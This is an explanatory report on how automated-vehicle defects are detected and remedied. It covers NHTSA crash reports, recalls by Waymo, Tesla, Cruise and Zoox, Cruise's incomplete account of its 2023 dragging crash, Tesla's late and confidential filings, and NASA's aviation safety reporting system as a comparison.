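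NHTSA opened two more evaluations in May 2024. One concerned Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, after two motorcyclists hit test cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles the following spring. The other covered 22 reports about Waymo, 17 of them about collisions, including some with gates, chains and parked cars. Waymo recalled 672 cars in June 2024 after one hit a telephone pole. In May 2025 it recalled the software on 1,212 cars because of the collisions with gates and chains.

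In the Cruise and Zoox cases, other road users hit the automated cars from behind. A count of only the crashes that were legally the automated car's fault might have left out these crashes and the evidence they gave of a braking problem.

The original order required companies to report all the crashes in these four cases, so NHTSA most likely learned of them from the mandated reports, although a company may have contacted the agency directly first. The Waymo reports also included possible traffic violations without a collision, which the order does not cover.

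### Tesla Autopilot: 956 crashes reviewed, 467 kept

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in August 2021. By then, the agency had received 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles (Fortune, 2024). The Standing General Order was two months old at the time, so few of those reports probably came through it.

The order became much more important as the investigation grew. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides the 956 crashes the agency reviewed into two groups. Staff studied the first group, 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, in detail using video, data logs and other records. The other 510 came through the order in about a year. For these, staff relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some.

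NHTSA classed 13% of the second group of crashes as indeterminate, compared with 15% of the first, even though it had thinner evidence for the second group. It was less confident in some of its judgements, but the narratives were evidently good enough for sorting crashes into types.

NHTSA set aside 489 of the 956 crashes because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types:

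| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road when its tyres lost grip, for example on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

Of the 467 crashes, 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the media, which NHTSA counted together. Only 12 appeared in owners' complaints, so an agency that relied on complaints alone would have seen very few of the crashes.

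The detailed records were still essential, because a crash form alone could not have shown what had gone wrong. In 109 of the frontal crashes, staff could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of those, it was at least five seconds. This suggested that drivers had stopped watching the road, and NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep their attention.

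In late 2023, NHTSA and Tesla discussed the agency's findings on the 467 crashes, 13 of which had been fatal. On 12 December, 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot and promised better warnings and less confusing controls.

Older NHTSA slides list targets of four months for a preliminary evaluation and 12 months for an engineering analysis. In the Autopilot investigation, these stages took about ten and 22 months. A government audit published during the investigation, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), criticised how the agency analysed defects more generally.

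### Ford's two night-time crashes

Two Ford electric cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways at night in February and March 2024, killing three people. Ford's monitoring had missed both crashes, so reports of them came from outside the company.

Two crashes were enough for NHTSA to quickly open an evaluation that April. It upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis in January 2025, with no recall by then. Deciding whether the system was defective took longer, partly because a human driver was also supposed to be watching the road.

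### Who first noticed the school bus problem?

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened an evaluation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The agency had no complaints or crashes on file. Waymo had no duty to report the event under the Standing General Order because there was no collision.

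There was some earlier evidence. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, but it doesn't report when the district noticed them. In Austin, cameras on the buses had been filming violations since August. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district reviewed its footage only because of the Atlanta incident, and that its drivers had reported nothing.

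Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, when the company's own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. This may not be the Atlanta event, which Waymo and NHTSA describe differently. Waymo also received violation notices, because Austin's rules require them to be sent to a vehicle's registered owner (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

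The company traced the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software in some cars classified them as blocking the school bus and needing to move.

This explanation probably does not cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, so at least seven of Austin's are missing from Waymo's count. The Atlanta records also begin three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

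Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo assured the school district on 5 November that updates were in place. The five violations show that the assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence that the fix had failed, because the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the update.

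The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The company refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

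By the time Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 cars had the new software. The filing put the cause and the promised remedy on the public record, where NHTSA could later check them against what the cars did.

### When one event is enough to recall a fleet

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo restricted its service the same day. Four days later, because of this one event, it decided on a recall that covered 3,791 cars.

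Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) estimates that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. Any of them was liable to make the same decision as the car in San Antonio, which happened to be the first to encounter that kind of flood. In a recall for a mechanical defect, such as a bad batch of bolts, most of the cars may be sound.

A large fleet also turns a rare failure into a regular one:

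expected failures per year = cars × encounters per car per year × chance of failure per encounter

Suppose, for illustration, that each car meets a flooded high-speed road once every two years and drives into the water one time in ten. One car would drive into the water once in 20 years, but a fleet of 3,791 cars would do so about 190 times a year (3,791 × 0.5 × 0.1). NHTSA reasoned similarly about the Atlanta bus incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

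Shared software also makes the remedy fast. Waymo owns all its cars and could restrict the whole fleet within a day, without writing to owners or booking repairs. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, as the August 2025 release did with a fault involving school buses.

### Where each signal came from

The times below run to the recall from the first event or, where several crashes prompted an investigation, from its opening.

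| Case | First source of the signal | Time to action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2021 | Crash, probably through a mandated report | About 4 months | Corrected software on 3 vehicles |
| Cruise hard braking | Crashes, probably through mandated reports | 20 months | Software update, 1,194 cars |
| Zoox, 2024 | Two crashes, probably through mandated reports | Less than a year | Software update, 258 vehicles |
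| Waymo, 2024 | Crash reports, plus reports of traffic violations | 12 months to the gates and chains recall | Software update, 1,212 cars |
| Tesla Autopilot | 11 reports of crashes, mostly before the order could have supplied them | 28 months | Changes to warnings and controls, 2,031,220 cars |
| Ford BlueCruise | Social media and federal investigators | Evaluation within about 2 months | No recall by January 2025 |
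| Waymo and school buses | Media report, then school bus cameras | 11 weeks; fix began after 6 | Software update, 3,067 cars |
| Waymo and flooded roads | The company | Restrictions the same day, recall decision in 4 days | Restrictions on 3,791 cars, with a final remedy to follow |

Mandated reports were most useful after collisions. The school bus and flood problems came to light through people with cameras and the company's own monitoring. Relying on people to film incidents is more worrying for a regulator, because NHTSA has declined to collect reports of near misses and might not have learned about the bus in Atlanta if nobody had filmed it.

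The company-led cases were also the fastest, but the comparison is skewed in their favor. Waymo could see exactly what its car had done in the flood, and no human driver shared the blame. In Tesla's case, NHTSA had to show that a design encouraged inattention across hundreds of different crashes. Also, if a company finds a fault and keeps quiet about it, the case never appears in a table like this one.

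A crash can still lead quickly to an investigation when the company reports it promptly. In January 2026 a Waymo struck and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA received the mandatory report on 28 January and opened an evaluation that month into whether the Waymo had driven cautiously enough.

### Why a remedy can fail

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Tesla's remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in cars that already had the remedy and worrying results from the agency's early tests. It lists 20 crashes of the types the agency had identified before, most of them reported under the order.

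Twenty crashes are not enough to show whether the remedy helped unless we also know how many miles the updated cars drove on Autopilot. The remedy's design is a better reason to doubt that it helped. One change made drivers switch on Autopilot with a single pull of a lever, to reduce confusion about which features were active, but the people who most needed this change could easily go without it. NHTSA found that on cars already on the road, the setting was off until the owner enabled it in a menu, and that the driver could turn it off again, even while driving.

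Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads, a problem NHTSA had already raised with the company. The agency asked why the recall remedy did not include these updates. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, told Fortune he found it hard to believe that much analysis had shown the recall's changes would improve safety.

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, almost 99%, had received the remedy, according to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a very high rate for a recall, but it measures only whether the software was installed, not whether drivers then watched the road.

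Waymo's school bus remedy, a software update, changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying put, but it did not protect against a wrong answer from a remote assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes such a case. On 12 January 2026, after the update, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

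NHTSA opened a recall query into this remedy in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked better, though schools were closed for part of that time. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks how outsiders can trust the next one.

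Waymo's freeway recalls followed a similar course. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended freeway driving and updated its software to recognise such zones better, completing the update on 29 June (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Eight more cars drove in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

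Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, this time for 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime. This restriction is much easier to verify than a software fix, because anyone can see whether a Waymo is on a freeway, while testing whether it recognises every kind of lane closure takes many closures and a long time.

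## Late and incomplete crash reports: Cruise and Tesla

Crash reports help NHTSA find defects only if companies file them on time and describe the crashes accurately. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), left the most damaging part of a crash out of its report. Two years later, NHTSA began asking Tesla why it had filed many of its reports months after the crashes.

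### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph.

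Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software wrongly labelled the crash as a side collision. It also failed to detect the woman under the car. Pulling out of traffic might have been reasonable after a scrape, but here it exposed her to further injury. Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, but the car alone caused the second movement, so that movement was the most important part of the crash for anyone looking for a defect.

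Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. The timeline below draws on the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state utilities commission, as well as the DMV's order and *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California.

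| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October, about 9:30 p.m. | The crash |
| Later that evening | Cruise staff gather facts at the scene and in an online "war room" |
| 3 October, 12:15 a.m. | Staff meet about the collision |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts a message about the crash on the company's chat system |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | The crisis team meets, then the senior leaders |
| Morning | Cruise briefs NHTSA by video call and does not mention the dragging |
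| During the day | Cruise also briefs the mayor's office, the DMV and three city agencies |
| Afternoon | Cruise files its one-day crash report with NHTSA, again without the dragging |
| Same day | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 12 October | Cruise files its ten-day report and does not correct the omission |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
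| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the briefings on 3 October, including some of those who spoke to officials.

### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it, assuming that officials would see the dragging and ask about it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the missing part aloud.

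The connection does not explain why Cruise's written report left out the dragging. NHTSA required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The agency had the full video by the end of the day, so for ten days or more its files contained a report and a recording that did not match.

The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which was also at the meeting, backed the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel could not conclusively establish which video Cruise had shown. A frozen video can look like a shorter clip, so both sides may have honestly described what they saw. In either case, nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had moved again.

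Cruise also did not initially tell the state utilities commission about the dragging, though its staff say the commission declined an offer to see the video. The commission requested data on 5 October, and Cruise responded on 19 October. In December the commission accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and making misleading public comments about their interactions.

San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments saw the full video without interruptions and, according to Cruise's employees, discussed the dragging with the company. Journalists saw only a clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

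Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging, but that its leaders were fixated on correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the initial collision. Cruise's openness with the city agencies supports this conclusion. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Cruise also later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission is stronger evidence about the written report than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion.

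The software engineer Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the law firm's report, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most major technology companies would have been. If he is right, regulators should expect similar omissions from other software companies.

### What it cost Cruise

| Date | Consequence | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends the permits for driverless testing and deployment | None |
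| November 2023 | Cruise recalls all 950 of its cars to update their software | None |
| 24 January 2024 | Quinn Emanuel completes its report | None |
| 2024 | Settlement with the state utilities commission | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | Consent order with NHTSA, including a plan to improve crash reporting | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Settlement of the federal criminal charge | $500,000 |
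| February 2025 | Cruise's robotaxi service ends for good, after GM withdrew its funding in late 2024 | None |

Chapman (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reported the NHTSA penalty, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* gives the sum Cruise paid the state commission. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000 when it faced a possible fine of $1.5 million.

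The criminal settlement is a deferred prosecution agreement. For three years, Cruise has to cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. If it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can take the original charge to court.

The payments total about $2.1 million, which is little for a company of GM's size. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and cut about a quarter of its workforce. The DMV suspended the permits until Cruise could show it had corrected the problems, though some accounts wrongly say it revoked them. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit, and the California State Assembly confirms that Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

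The DMV suspended the deployment permit both because of the omission and because it judged the cars unsafe, since one had moved with a person underneath it. It might therefore have suspended the permit even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first day. The DMV also did not yet have its newer powers to impose milder restrictions.

### How the omission came to light

The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. Cruise had given several agencies different amounts of information, so officials could discover what it had left out by talking to one another. The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, so the DMV could then request the footage to confirm it. The highway patrol had also attended the meeting, so the DMV and Cruise were not the only witnesses in their dispute over what Cruise had disclosed.

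If Cruise had sent only its written report, and only to NHTSA, the agency would have read that a human-driven car threw a pedestrian in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard. NHTSA would have had little reason to examine what the Cruise car did after stopping, or to suspect that 950 cars might do the same.

The truth would probably still have come out, because the woman survived and could have sued, and photographs of the scene showed that the car had moved. But a lawsuit can take months to produce such evidence, and the other cars could have stayed on the road in the meantime. Finding her under the car would not by itself have shown rescuers that it had stopped and started again.

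### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit query, an investigation into whether Tesla was meeting its reporting duties. Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, although most had a reporting deadline of one or five days. It had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

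The first version of NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent in September, listed 123 potentially late reports. NHTSA had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in some cars might have kept crash data from reaching Tesla. It also understood that some of Tesla's data sources had failed to identify crashes as intended, and that the company was searching older data for them.

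Whether Tesla missed its deadlines depends on when it first had "notice" of each crash. If a car never transmitted its data, Tesla may not have known about the crash. If Tesla received the data but its software failed to flag the crash, the company has a weaker excuse. NHTSA therefore asked for the date of first notice for every report on the list.

Late reports can mislead people even when the rules allow them. Suppose 30 reportable crashes happen every month and a third of the reports arrive six months late. The data for the latest six months will show only 20 crashes a month, as if crashes had fallen by a third. Someone checking whether a recent recall had worked could easily mistake the missing reports for an improvement.

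NHTSA could spot the delays by comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report, but finding crashes that Tesla never reported requires information from other sources. In its September letter, NHTSA said it had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes involving Autopilot or "Full Self-Driving" that the company might not have reported. It asked Tesla to list every reportable crash of this kind.

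In October NHTSA replaced that letter with a revised one that dropped the request for a list. It asked instead how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits, including allegations that its own data did not support. Citing a newspaper article, it also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. The new questions were less work for Tesla to answer, but a description of its procedures was less likely to reveal missing crashes than the list would have been.

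Tesla replied on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep much of it permanently confidential. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty. Outsiders therefore have only Tesla's statement that it has fixed the problem.

### Should crash narratives be confidential?

Tesla also withholds from the public most of what it tells NHTSA about individual crashes. Lambert (2026) calculates in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla filed about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, nearly 4,000, and kept the narrative confidential in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of theirs. Lambert believes Tesla's customers drive the most miles with driver assistance, which could explain its large share of the reports.

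Tesla's main argument for keeping its crash data confidential is that rivals could learn from it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which accompanied its reply about the late reports, said that competitors could use the material to improve their own software and their methods of investigating incidents. Tesla made a similar request in March 2026 for data on eight reported crashes. When the Washington Post sued NHTSA for crash records, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. A rival with both the narratives and the version numbers could, for instance, work out which software release had trouble with which kind of junction.

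A federal judge largely accepted this argument. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge found the narratives and version data confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown such harm for data on whether a car was within the conditions its system was designed for.

Confidentiality might also make reports more candid, because a company may admit more to a regulator than to the press. Tesla's other arguments are weaker. It said "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand, but an accurate account of a crash can also hurt a brand, because buyers reasonably care about safety. It also noted that its reply contained vehicle identification numbers, but NHTSA could remove those without withholding everything else.

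The other carmakers' openness suggests that a company can describe a crash without revealing valuable secrets. Tesla had been the only operator of automated cars to withhold every crash narrative, but in May 2026 it released all 17 for its robotaxis, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, so Tesla had also been withholding facts in its own favour.

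The narratives also showed that a remote human operator was driving the car in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. For those crashes, a safety engineer would want to examine the operators' training and their view of the road before blaming the self-driving software.

A crash can still be identified when its narrative is withheld. Lambert identifies fatal Tesla crashes by matching the place, vehicle and time in the redacted reports with local news and police accounts. This is slow and much less likely to succeed for crashes that never made the news.

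Tesla's redactions also make it harder for anyone outside NHTSA to notice that a narrative is wrong. San Francisco's police had seen the full Cruise video and could have pointed out the missing 20 feet if they had also been able to read Cruise's report to NHTSA. NHTSA could allow similar checks by publishing a plain account of what happened on the road and withholding only the software version and technical analysis. Police, witnesses and victims often already know much of what happened, so publishing the account would reveal little to competitors.

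## Confidential reporting by pilots and controllers

Tesla gives NHTSA an account of each reportable crash but keeps most of these accounts from the public. In American aviation, by contrast, NASA publishes pilots' accounts of their mistakes without identifying the pilots. This system grew out of a 1974 crash that happened six weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar one.

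### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain about 25 miles short of Dulles Airport, near Washington, as it descended. All 85 passengers and seven crew died, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a summary by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation.

The NTSB's accident report describes a misunderstanding over the phrase "cleared for the approach", which a controller used when the crew were still about 44 nautical miles from the navigation beacon they were flying towards. The captain concluded that he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, but that altitude was safe only after a point called Round Hill, which the plane had not reached. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route to Round Hill, discussed it with his crew, and decided that the clearance still allowed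 1,800. The plane hit the ground at an elevation of about 1,675 feet.

Pilots generally assumed that a controller guiding them by radar would add an altitude limit if they needed one. The controllers did not class this flight as a "radar arrival", so they considered the captain responsible for staying clear of the hills.

About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had descended to 1,800 feet too early on the same approach and survived. The airline, which NASA identifies as United, had an anonymous reporting scheme. It learned of the mistake and warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never saw the warning. The NTSB regretted that nobody had been able to report the event freely, which could have alerted every airline in time.

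NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) attributes the reporting system to this lack of information sharing between airlines. But TWA and the US Air Force had both already told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach", although FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no such problem. Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2016) says the FAA also heard about the United incident at the time, while NASA's other accounts say the information stayed within United.

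Another warning to the FAA might therefore have achieved nothing. A notice to TWA's pilots about that specific approach would have been more likely to help, because the captain already doubted the altitude and was looking for a reason to trust or reject it.

### From the FAA to NASA

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. It asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

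The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and process the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots and, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, wanted the reports for its research on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

The separation is incomplete because the FAA pays most of the running costs of a system that often points out faults in the FAA's own charts and procedures.

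### What happens to a report

Anyone can report an event or just a hazard. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026) lists 9,881 reports received in April 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent half of them. General aviation pilots, who mostly fly privately, sent 1,579, flight attendants sent 1,502, and air traffic controllers sent 347.

In the same newsletter, the first officer of an MD-11, a large jet, reported a problem during an automatic landing. Some 20 to 30 feet above the runway, the autopilot abruptly pushed the nose down and disconnected. The plane bounced, and the crew flew a second approach and landed by hand. Nobody was hurt and the plane had no visible damage, so a reporting requirement triggered only by harm would have missed a potentially serious automation failure.

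NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how the staff, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, handle each report:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
2. If it describes a hazard that someone could fix, they may send an alert to the organisation responsible.
3. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis.
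4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything uncertain.
5. The staff remove identifying details and return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and serves as proof of filing.
6. They code the report, add it to a public database and destroy the original.

The telephone call makes up for some of the weaknesses of a written form. An analyst can ask what the pilot saw on the display, or why a wrong instruction seemed right. But if a pattern emerges two years later, NASA can no longer call the people involved, because it deliberately keeps no record of who they were.

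FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share of reports that enter the public database at less than 20%. Published reports include the narrative, which helps readers understand why people made mistakes. Until 1995, though, staff also deleted the aircraft's make and model when they de-identified reports, so an outside researcher could not have used the database to find a fault common to one model.

### Two kinds of protection

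The system offers pilots two separate protections, which people often describe simply as immunity. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), advisory circular 00-46F, explains both.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA has also promised not to seek reporters' identities, and says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

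The other limits penalties when the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example from radar records. The FAA can still investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, however, if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
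- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The ten-day deadline applies only to the waiver of penalties. If a pilot strays into restricted airspace and reports it a month later, the FAA still cannot use the report as evidence, but it can suspend the pilot based on radar records. If the FAA records a violation but waives the penalty, the five-year condition can still rule out a waiver for the next violation.

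Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, without removing the names. The form includes a warning not to use it for either. Controllers covered by their own reporting programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), get their protection from penalties through that programme instead.

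### Alerts and their results

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It sent 52 alerts that month, about one for every 190 reports it received. In the system's first quarter, it sent 130 alerts based on 1,464 reports, or about one for every 11, according to the early paper *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

That decline doesn't necessarily mean the system has become worse at finding hazards. Many reports are now copies of ones that employees first sent to their own airline, and some of the easiest problems have presumably been fixed.

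An alert has no legal force. NASA's *Program Outputs* explains that the system has no operational authority and depends on others to act. Some of them do:

- In 2019, NASA alerted Dallas-Fort Worth airport to a report about the brightness of lights set into a runway. The airport tried several settings, asked pilots which they preferred, and lowered the default, as Keller and Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describe.
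- In 2023, an alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that it would enlarge the painted "X" on a closed piece of pavement and move it nearer the runway.
- Another 2023 alert led the FAA to find that two charts disagreed about a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait. Pilots' charts and controllers' charts gave different directions. The FAA said it should have them corrected by 5 October.

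The Dallas case is the best documented, because the airport cited the NASA report by number and said it had already made the change, while the other two replies were promises to act. The chart error most resembles the 1974 problem, since a pilot and a controller could each have followed their instructions correctly and still expected the plane to turn in opposite directions.

NASA says its reports also contributed to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. Other evidence and organisations also shaped such rules, so the reports' contribution is much harder to determine.

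Connell's figures give a better idea of how often alerts lead to action. From 2006 to 2015, NASA issued 2,212 alerts and received 939 responses, which it counts as a response rate of 42%. The responses break down as follows:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Recipient disputed the facts | 22% |
| Recipient acted because of the alert | 21% |
| Recipient had already begun to act | 15% |
| Alert gave too little information | 12% |
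| Recipient had started to act but not finished | 11% |
| Recipient agreed with the facts but saw no problem | 7% |
| Recipient was still investigating | 5% |
| Recipient agreed but could not solve the problem | 3% |
| Problem was outside the recipient's jurisdiction | 3% |
| No response expected | 1% |

The 21% who acted because of the alert amount to about 197 responses, or roughly 9 for every 100 alerts. Including those who had started but not finished raises the rate to about 14 per 100. Some recipients may have fixed a problem without replying, so the true number could be higher.

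Recipients disputed the facts slightly more often than they reported a completed action. Such disputes are predictable because NASA sends alerts quickly, without verifying the reports behind them. Checking an airport light that turns out to be working takes little effort, but an unverified report would be a poor basis for grounding a fleet.

The alerts do well on the first three parts of the four-part test for an actionable signal. They go to an organisation that can act, they usually name the airport, chart or equipment, and they can go out within days. They do worst on the fourth part, documented action, mainly because nobody has to respond to them.

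### Why the totals don't measure safety

As with other incident counts, NASA's totals depend partly on how willing people are to report, and that can change overnight.

Air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 1% of the annual intake of NASA's reporting system in previous years to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The increase came from ATSAP, which gave controllers an easier way to report and sent copies to NASA, rather than from a matching rise in carelessness.

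Exposure changes too. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, because the pandemic had emptied the skies.

A rise in reports can be just as ambiguous. *Airline Close Calls*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes a New York Times investigation that found near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether safety had worsened or people were reporting more.

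Even if people's willingness to report never changed, the data would have three other problems. NASA asks both pilots to report an event they share, so there are more reports than events until analysts match them. The analysts then choose which reports enter the public database, so its contents partly reflect their interests. The reports can also be wrong. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

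The reports can still show that a type of incident occurs. If 50 credible reports describe 50 separate runway mix-ups at one airport, there were at least 50, however many went unreported. The reports can also show why a mix-up happened and reveal a hazard while it is still rare. By mid-2016, NASA had put glare from solar power towers on its watch list after only 12 reports.

To measure a rate, NASA tried a different method, a survey of airline pilots called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compared it with the national survey of crime victims. That survey questions a sample of the population, including people who never went to the police. For pilots, the calculation is:

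event rate = events that the sampled pilots recall ÷ hours that they flew

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen pilots flew 60,000 hours in total over the past two months and recall 30 events of a certain kind. The rate is then 0.5 events per 1,000 hours. If two of the pilots flew together and both recall the same event, they also both report the hours from that flight, so the double counting largely cancels out.

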